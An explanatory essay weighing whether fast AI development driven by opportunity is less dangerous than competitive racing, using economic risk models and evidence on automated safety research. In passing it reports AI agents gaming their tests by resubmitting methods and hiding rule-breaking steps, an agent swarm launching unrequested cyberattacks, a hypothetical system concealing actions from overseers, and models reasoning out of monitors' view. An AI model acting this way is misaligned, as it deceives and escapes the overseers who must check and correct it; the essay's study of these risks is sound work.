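# Whether rapid AI progress driven by opportunity is less dangerous than racing

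## What is the difference between racing and moving fast because you can?

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. In 2026 the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their systems are improving quickly. The computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later its best model could finish tasks that take a person twelve hours, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

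Many people who build AI systems think that AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, and that developing it quickly adds to the danger. The field moves fast partly because the work is promising and keeps getting easier, and partly because each developer worries that somebody else might get there first. To judge whether one kind of speed is more dangerous than the other, we first need a way to tell them apart.

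### A test for racing

Writers on AI use the word "race" loosely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines racing by motive, with nations and corporations feeling that they must build and deploy AI rapidly to secure their positions and survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, combines rivalry, rapid development and the release of unsafe systems in a single definition of "competitive dynamics". That is convenient for a survey, but it assumes the link between rivalry and danger that needs testing. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, defines racing as development at maximum speed, whatever the reason.

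A better test is to ask how fast a developer would go if no rival could get there first and everything else stayed the same. The pace it would still choose is opportunity-driven progress, and any speed beyond that is racing. Racing is therefore a matter of degree. If a company would take eighteen months to build its next system without rivals but takes twelve, racing accounts for the six-month difference.

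*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a firm with no competitor. The firm advances its technology only as long as each further step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the step's risk of losing everything. With a rival in the market, the technology always gets at least that far and may go further. The model examines how far firms go and holds their speed fixed, so it is related to the test but doesn't match it exactly. It still shows that a developer without rivals takes risks, and will take quite large ones if the profits are large enough.

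Some developers have more or less answered the test themselves. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace. If they meant it, some of the present speed is racing. But a rival who has paused is not quite the same as no rival, because the pause can end. A promise to slow down is also easy to make while nobody has met its condition.

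### Where the speed comes from

Computing power is the most visible source of rapid AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, and a developer would benefit from that with or without competitors. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth in computing power comes from bigger budgets rather than cheaper chips. A developer without competitors would also spend heavily on something this lucrative, but it probably would not raise its budget as steeply. The spending beyond what it would choose on its own counts as racing.

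Better methods are a clearer example of moving fast because you can. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten or more. A technique that halves the cost of training would do so even for a company with no competitors, although companies may have funded some of the research behind it because they had rivals.

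When developers hurry to build valuable products, only part of that speed is racing. Money is worth more if it comes a year sooner, so even a developer with no rivals would hurry a little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning the revenue open to it if every possible customer bought. But some of that money is a reward for having the product first, rather than for having it at all. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the reward for being first as a contest over a prize of fixed size. If every laboratory in the model arrived a month earlier, no laboratory's odds of winning would change. Hurrying to win such a prize is purely racing, because without competitors there would be no reason to hurry for it.

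AI also helps with AI research. The full version of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that builds the next, more capable AI. Anthropic writes that this has not arrived, but that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and restated the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. All of this passes the test, since a monopolist would have the same assistants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names AI's growing ability to build AI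 as the main cause of the acceleration since the summer. If that is right, a large part of the recent speed would remain even if every rival disappeared.

Fear of rivals fails the test by definition. Few people dispute that this fear exists. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, mentions "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally.

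### Capability, pace and safety effort

People who argue about "speed" often have three different quantities in mind. Capability is what the systems can do at a given moment. Pace is how fast capability rises. Safety effort is the work a developer puts into making each system safe before moving on to the next. A race can raise the pace, reduce the safety effort, or both, and an author's conclusions depend heavily on which of these the author assumes.

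Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, built a small model of each kind. In one, each player divides its effort between safety and capability, so moving faster means doing less safety work. In the other, each player chooses only its speed and has no control over the amount of safety work. Gan's laboratories resemble the players in the second model. They all spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and decide only how much to put into capability research, so any extra danger from competition in Gan's main model has to come from the pace. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would have both effects. It would leave the world less time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and would divert resources from safety research.

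Corner-cutting, in the strict sense, is spending less on safety at a given pace than the developer would spend without rivals. The definition holds pace fixed because moving faster can reduce the safety work on each system without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose a developer has forty people working on safety and releases a new system every year. Each system gets 480 person-months of attention. If the developer starts releasing a system every six months with the same forty people, each gets 240, though no manager has cut a corner. A monopolist whose AI assistants had doubled its pace would see the same drop, unless the assistants sped up the safety work just as much. OpenAI hopes for something like this, and argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

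### Hazard, and who bears it

Comparing dangers at different speeds requires a measure that accounts for time. The usual one is the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In a simple example from Gan, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

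All three quantities enter Gan's formula for the hazard at any moment:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is capability, and h(F) is the danger of having systems that capable. The term with k(F) is the danger of advancing, which grows with the pace. S is accumulated knowledge about making AI safe, and it scales both dangers down. The formula has no term for motive, so the reason for moving fast can affect the risk only through capability, pace or safety knowledge.

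A developer can move too fast even without fear of being overtaken, because it does not count the danger its speed creates for others (the hazard externality). For example, three laboratories might each be worth $100 billion and face a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. If one of them adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of that catastrophe by releasing a month early, its own expected loss is $0.3 billion, while the expected loss to the three together is $0.9 billion. If the month is worth $0.5 billion to that laboratory, it will release early and leave the three together worse off. Gan therefore treats this effect separately from the contest for the prize, although both disappear when one company owns everything.

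Even without a race, AI development can harm everyone else. Gan's benchmark treats the laboratories as a single actor but still leaves out losses beyond their own stakes, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. A lone developer that considers only its own losses will move faster than the public would want. Opportunity-driven progress can therefore also be too fast, and showing that a company is not racing does not prove that its pace is safe.

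### Two laboratories with one schedule

Two hypothetical laboratories, Larch and Rowan, will each release their next system in twelve months, and each has sixty people testing it. Larch's nearest competitor is more than five years behind. Larch chose twelve months because its methods work, chips are cheap and hospitals are waiting for the product. Rowan would rather take eighteen months, but it expects a competitor to release in fourteen.

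If two systems and their testing are alike, the systems are equally dangerous on the day of release, whether or not their developers were racing. The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose that in the tenth month testers find that the system conceals some of its actions from its overseers, and that a repair will take four months. Larch can wait and lose only four months' revenue, but Rowan would lose that revenue and might also lose first place. Or suppose that Rowan's competitor goes bankrupt. Rowan can then return to its eighteen months, while Larch has no reason to change anything.

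Rowan may also have cut corners by hiring sixty testers, if it would have hired ninety on the same twelve-month schedule without a rival. An outsider couldn't detect this by counting testers, because both laboratories have the same number.

Real cases are harder, because there is rarely a Larch. A large opportunity attracts rivals, so the fields that move fast because the work is promising are usually also crowded. If crowded fields had more accidents than quiet ones, we would not know whether competition or speed was the cause. Competition also creates opportunity. When a company builds a data centre for fear of a competitor, a few years later it provides cheap computing power that makes the next project attractive in its own right.

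It is hard to tell from companies' behavior alone whether they are racing or moving fast because they can. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing. When the risk is high, the firm would prefer to stop, but only if its rival also stops. Two firms that both continue could be in either situation. Companies' own explanations don't help much either, since it is convenient for a company to say that its rivals leave it no choice, whether or not that is true.

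### Three views of the danger

One view is that speed itself makes AI less safe, because capabilities grow faster than people learn to control them, and it matters little whether ambition or fear drives the pace. Amodei's case for slowing down rests largely on this view. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against rivalry between states, but it also assumes that rapid development leaves less room for caution and for society to adapt.

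Others think competition makes developers careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, yet all of them end up in about the same relative positions. Karpf thinks an outright race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes unsafe development to falling behind competitors.

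Some people also think racing can reduce the risk if it keeps careful developers in front. In 2022, Grace disputed the underlying worry that reckless developers will get there first if careful ones slow down. Anthropic applies this reasoning to states, and hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China. Amodei's "race to the top" is a similar idea, in which a successful and careful company draws its rivals towards its own safety practices. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that this means rushing and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

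## Is speed dangerous when nobody is competing?

Larch, the hypothetical laboratory whose nearest competitor is more than five years behind, could spend twenty-four months on its next system instead of twelve without being overtaken. People who think speed itself is dangerous expect the slower schedule to be safer, but that depends on how Larch uses the extra year. If nobody learns anything during the delay, the system will be as dangerous as it would have been after twelve months.

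### What the extra time is for

Hiring more people doesn't speed up all safety research, because some of it has to happen in order. Researchers must find a fault before they can design a repair, and retrain the system before they can see whether the repair worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a slow loop in which a researcher thinks of a method, tries it, and checks that the repair holds in new situations and hasn't made the model less capable. Suppose each turn of the loop takes Larch six weeks, so it finishes eight in a year. With twice as many researchers, it could work on twice as many faults, but a fault that needs twelve turns would still be there at release.

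Developers also learn a great deal about a model only once people use it. By then they may have nearly finished its successor, and what they learned may not apply to it. For example, one way to catch misbehaviour is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer that had just learned to read one model's reasoning well would find that skill less useful on the next. Developers get less use out of each lesson when models follow one another faster.

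Laws take longer still, and Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can need several years to act. Four years ago AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the leading AI companies' software. Legislators could not simply have started earlier, because in 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take. A law drafted then might well have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now wants mandatory testing, and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Fast progress makes the dilemma worse by shortening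 the period in which legislators know what to regulate and can still regulate it in time.

Larch would face all of these problems without a single competitor.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, is the most prominent recent argument along these lines. He proposes pacing, which means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. People still have to decide what to test, interpret the results and agree on rules, and they do none of this much faster than they did last year.

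His other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In this forecast, the danger grows because the agents become more capable while their alignment stays the same.

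Amodei does not think slower is always safer. He writes that the idea of pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying such dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do show these behaviours, so researchers can now study them. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

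He is probably right that a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment researchers, but it might have helped legislators more. They could have started setting up the testing bodies he now wants, even without knowing which dangers to regulate.

Others doubt that a year or two is enough now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping with the research.

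### Why going faster could be safer

By contrast, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They discuss technology as a whole, but mention calls to pause AI as an example of the view they oppose.

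They begin with state risk, which builds up for as long as systems of a given capability exist. If many people can engineer a dangerous virus, for example, every year brings some chance that one of them will do it. The total danger then depends on how long the world stays at each level of technology:

total hazard = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

If the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed of progress halves the cumulative hazard, because society spends half as long at each level. Suppose a society spends ten years at levels where the hazard is 2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If it gets through the same levels in five years, the chance is a little under 10 percent. Going faster may raise the danger this year, because the society reaches the riskier levels sooner, but it lowers the danger overall.

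A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the idea, suspected that speeding through the peak of risk would stop helping if the peak were high enough. In this model, a society that is going to cross the peak anyway halves its exposure there by crossing twice as fast, however high the peak is. The objection holds only if going faster makes the peak higher.

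A society could also stop before the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that stopping is safe only if the present is perfectly safe, since any constant hazard leads to catastrophe if it lasts forever. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. This is a strong argument against stopping permanently, but a much weaker one against taking an extra year, which adds only one year of state risk.

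The model also assumes that technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could become safe because richer societies will pay more for safety. They illustrate this with a hazard proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of its possible consumption that a society allows itself, and β is larger than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves. Doubling A doubles the hazard, but halving x divides it by four, so the society ends up half as likely to be destroyed in any given year. In practice, it would use only part of the gain for safety and consume the rest. They expect risk to rise at first, while people are poor and eager to consume, and to fall later.

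This requires someone who considers the total loss and can act on it. Larch might consider only its own losses, and if Amodei is right about Congress, the government would act late.

The argument's biggest weakness is its assumption that safety measures speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and give an example in which they don't. The hazard at time t is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and the second factor represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Amodei has the same kind of worry about AI research, that capability will speed up while the means of controlling it lag behind.

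### What each step adds

Unlike state risk, step risk comes from each advance to a new, untested level of capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it transition risk and compare the simplest version to Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger three times in an hour is no more dangerous than pulling it three times in a year, so speed doesn't change the total risk, although stopping early would reduce it.

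Speed does matter if steps become more dangerous when they come close together. Suppose the monthly hazard grows with the square of the pace. A developer that doubles its pace then faces four times the hazard for half as many months, which doubles its total risk. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) allows for this in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Faster growth then raises step risk while lowering state risk, and the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. According to the abstract of that version, the safest rate "may easily be high".

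2PM, a business publication, concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but the passage it quotes doesn't support that. If the safest rate of progress is above zero, a permanent halt is a mistake, yet today's pace could still be well above it.

Larch's decision about its next system involves both kinds of risk, and a simple formula combines them:

H = aT + K × e^(−sT)

T is the number of months Larch takes, and a is the monthly state risk from systems that already exist. K is the step risk of releasing the new system immediately, with no further safety work. Safety learning reduces that step risk at a rate of s per month. H is the cumulative hazard, and the probability of catastrophe is again 1 − e^(−H). The formula is similar to Gan's but simpler, and it has no term for a rival.

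For illustration, let a be 0.005 and K be 1. If s is 0.1, each month of work removes nearly a tenth of the remaining step risk. Over twenty-four months, H is 0.12 + 0.09, or 0.21, and the probability of catastrophe is 19 percent. Over twelve months, H is 0.06 + 0.30, or 0.36, and the probability is 30 percent. If s is zero, Larch learns nothing by waiting, and the shorter schedule is slightly safer.

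| Rate of safety learning (s) | Risk over 24 months | Risk over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 8% |

In the last row, where learning is very fast, Larch has learned nearly everything it needs within twelve months, so another year mostly adds state risk. With these values of a and K, halving the schedule raises the risk only if s is between about 0.006 and 0.23.

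Waiting too long also raises the risk. When s is 0.1, the safest schedule is about thirty months, with a risk of 18 percent. At sixty months the risk is back up to 26 percent. When s is 0.02, the safest schedule is nearly six years, and even then the risk is 45 percent.

Much of the disagreement about speed is about the value of s. In the second part of his essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks developers can change the odds. In the formula, this means s is well above zero. Lifland's position is closer to the row for 0.02, where an extra year helps but is not nearly enough.

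### Whether safety research can keep up

So far we have assumed that s stays the same when Larch halves its schedule. But the AI that speeds up capability research might also speed up safety research. If s doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk over twelve months would be 14 percent, which is lower than the 19 percent over twenty-four months at the old rate. Safety research would only have to become about 58 percent faster for Larch to break even, because the shorter schedule also halves the state risk.

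In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains why people hope AI can do this research. Learning to build superintelligence safely could require a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. AI systems that matched the best human experts could do the work much faster.

Chen and colleagues tested how far this has come. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to two days. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results. Each training run took about half an hour on a single chip. If the agents shared the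 work evenly, each completed the loop about thirty times on a typical failure, whereas Larch completed it eight times in a year.

The AI agents' best methods worked on all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to come up with a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

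The contest favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result is still good evidence that AI can greatly speed up some safety work. In another experiment, Anthropic had nine agents work on a training problem for a total of 800 hours. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

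These tasks can all be scored, so an agent can try a hundred repairs and keep the best. Researchers have no such score for many of the most important questions, such as which line of research is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI models on that kind of judgment in August 2026. They gave the models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human experts and 50 percent for guessing.

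The test has only 92 pairs, so luck alone typically moves a score by about five percentage points, and even the best result is not far from guessing. It also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research will succeed. Anthropic explains that people often disagree about proposals, so the designers looked for cases where people agreed.

A worse possibility is that automated research produces convincing but wrong results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such results could lead researchers to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is deliberately sabotaging the work. Chen and colleagues' experiment showed small signs of this problem. They detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid steps that broke the rules.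 The researchers had written the rules in advance and monitored the code. But on questions without a clear test, a developer could think its safety learning had doubled when it had hardly changed, and shorten its schedule as a result.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, shows how the pace of AI can change what safety researchers work on. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Lindsey's reasons only partly support the conclusion that haste is crowding out deeper research. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, researchers more urgently need ways to inspect them from the inside. The team also has to investigate incidents in which AI systems have misbehaved. A slower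 developer would probably feel these immediate pressures less.

But Lindsey also reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. That would be a good reason to change direction however fast AI was progressing. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, more than six months before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei, so the acceleration can't be the whole explanation for the change.

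### Does speed now mean slower progress later?

Another argument for going fast is that early speed can leave less room for rapid progress later. A developer that spends heavily now and uses up the easy improvements will have fewer left, so the most dangerous stretch may go more slowly. If it holds back, chips and methods may keep improving in the meantime, and it could make a sudden leap when it resumes. Budgets can't keep growing as they have. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the cost of a training run would rise from a billion dollars today to more than the world's annual economic output within ten years.

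Amodei's 2023 view strengthens this argument. If models teach researchers little until they are fairly capable, it makes sense to trade early months for later ones. Suppose Larch spends twelve months on an early stretch where s is 0.02, then twelve on a late stretch where s is 0.1. With a and K as before, its risk is 30 percent. If Larch cuts the early stretch to six months and keeps the late stretch at twelve, the risk stays at about 30 percent, because it loses very little learning and spends less time exposed to state risk. If half of the time saved is added to the late stretch, making it fifteen months, the risk falls to 26 percent.

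But early progress may speed up later progress instead. Successful products bring in money for bigger training runs, and capable models help build their successors. If Larch's six-month saving also shortens the late stretch to nine months, its risk rises to 35 percent. The growing role of AI in AI research makes this scenario more plausible than it was a few years ago.

A shortage of money or chips reduces the danger only if it slows developers down before they build the most dangerous systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that one or two more years of the current trend would probably be enough to produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, the slowdown may come too late to reduce the danger.

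## Does competition make developers less careful at the same speed?

Larch may choose an unwise pace, but it never has to skip a test to stay ahead. Rowan, the hypothetical laboratory that expects a competitor to release in fourteen months, might have to. People who blame competition rather than speed think rivals make a developer less careful even when its release date stays the same. If they are right, two laboratories with the same schedule can pose very different risks.

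The formula for Larch's risk gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose Rowan keeps to twelve months but moves some of its best safety researchers to the product launch, and so learns half as much about safety each month. The learning rate s falls from 0.1 to 0.05, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 46 percent even though the release date hasn't moved.

| Schedule | s = 0.1 | s = 0.05 |
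|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 19% | 34% |
| 12 months | 30% | 46% |

Starting from the top left, halving the learning rate does slightly more damage than halving the schedule. Both halve what the laboratory learns before release, but the shorter schedule also reduces the time exposed to existing systems.

Halving the learning rate is a severe cut, though, and a smaller safety budget need not reduce safety proportionally. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power it uses for safety. A laboratory would then have to give up all dedicated safety computing to halve its learning rate. If it cut that computing by half, it would learn only 15 percent more slowly, and the risk over twelve months would rise from 30 to 34 percent. These returns are guesses, and a laboratory that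 relies on a few irreplaceable people for safety could lose much more by moving them to other work.

### A race without a clock

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of corner-cutting. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of precaution, q, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's q is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

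A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures hostility. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same q, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth q × e to it, because the AI works with probability q and a working AI of its own is worth e more than a rival's. Against this, the AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and with n teams it wins one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

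q × e / μ = 1 / n, so q = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

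The teams behave differently once they know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, because they can't win otherwise. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader considers only its lead over the second team, and sets q, its level of precaution, to that lead divided by e. When e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 takes almost no precautions and the chance of disaster is 90 percent, while a leader ahead by 1 or more is completely safe.

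The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk, and the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) at 3, five teams are more dangerous than two (17 percent risk against 8). With μ at 6, five teams are safer (0.5 percent against 2), because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

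The finding about information is less secure than the others. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* summarizes a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when a small advantage is enough to decide the race. Teams that know one another's capabilities may discover that the gap between them is large and compete less.

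*Racing to the Precipice* models teams racing to be first, but not how long the race takes. Its results would be the same for a race of six months or sixty years. All of the danger comes from the precautions the winner skipped, which makes the model the purest version of the view that competition, rather than speed, is the problem.

The model also assumes much of its conclusion. Its precautions have no downside except that they set a team back in the race, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and cause no disasters. Real precautions also take money and time, which a monopolist would like to save, perhaps even at some risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues show how rivalry alone could make developers careless, but not how careful the same developers would be without it.

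Gan's model tends toward the opposite conclusion. Laboratories in the model can't choose how much computing power to devote to safety, but if they could, they would devote more, even in the middle of a race. They would take it from serving customers, which earns them nothing in the model. So whether competition makes developers cut corners depends on what safety work displaces. They have more reason to cut safety work if it displaces work that would keep them ahead. Employing a safety researcher who could equally well be improving the next model does this, while hiring an outside auditor does it much less.

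Competition can also undo safety work even when no laboratory skimps on safety. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the laboratories kept to their old pace, but because speed has become less dangerous, they raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all they have left. A monopolist might also speed up somewhat for the same reason.

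### More rivals or more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models speed and safety together. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

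In this model, AGI can arrive sooner because the industry splits into more firms or because each firm gets more resources. When the industry splits, firms shift resources from safety to speed, even if their combined resources stay the same, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources also always brings AGI forward, but it can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how many firms there are.

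The effect of extra resources on safety changes direction at a critical market size. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because each can then work on both speed and safety. Beyond the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A firm in a market below that size can expect to be better off if it achieves AGI, while a firm in a larger market expects to be worse off and races anyway.

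A firm might race to build AGI even if it expects to regret the result. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose three equally matched firms compete for a prize worth 100, and AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. A firm that stays in expects to gain about 13 from the prize and lose 60 from the catastrophe, for a total of −47. If it leaves and the other two carry on just as dangerously, it expects −60. Each firm therefore stays in unless its leaving would bring the chance of catastrophe below 47 percent, even though all three would prefer that nobody built AGI.

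Impatience is one explanation for the critical size. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon, and may give up some safety to get it sooner. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so the firm has less reason to hurry and can spend more of its budget on safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI wants it late, which gives it some reason to hold back. Extra resources make a long delay harder to achieve, so holding back is worth less, while the value of winning stays the same.

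This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that the cause of speed matters. Cheaper chips are much like extra resources for every firm. In an industry with few developers, they could make AGI arrive sooner and make it safer, while a new competitor that sped it up by the same number of months would make it more dangerous. In a crowded industry, both would add to the danger, and it would matter much less whether opportunity or rivalry had caused the speed.

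Nobody knows which side of the line the real industry is on. UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while building the technology as fast as they can. But they would behave this way whether they expected to lose from AGI and raced anyway, or thought it dangerous but still worth having. The model also counts only the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, so it leaves out the state risk that builds up while the world waits.

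Other models disagree about whether more competitors are worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. All the players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. The biggest change comes when a second competitor enters, and further competitors make the players less reckless. But in the model Polborn published with two other economists a year later, firms become more reckless as their number grows. In most of these models, adding a second developer looks dangerous, but the effect of adding a fourth depends on the details.

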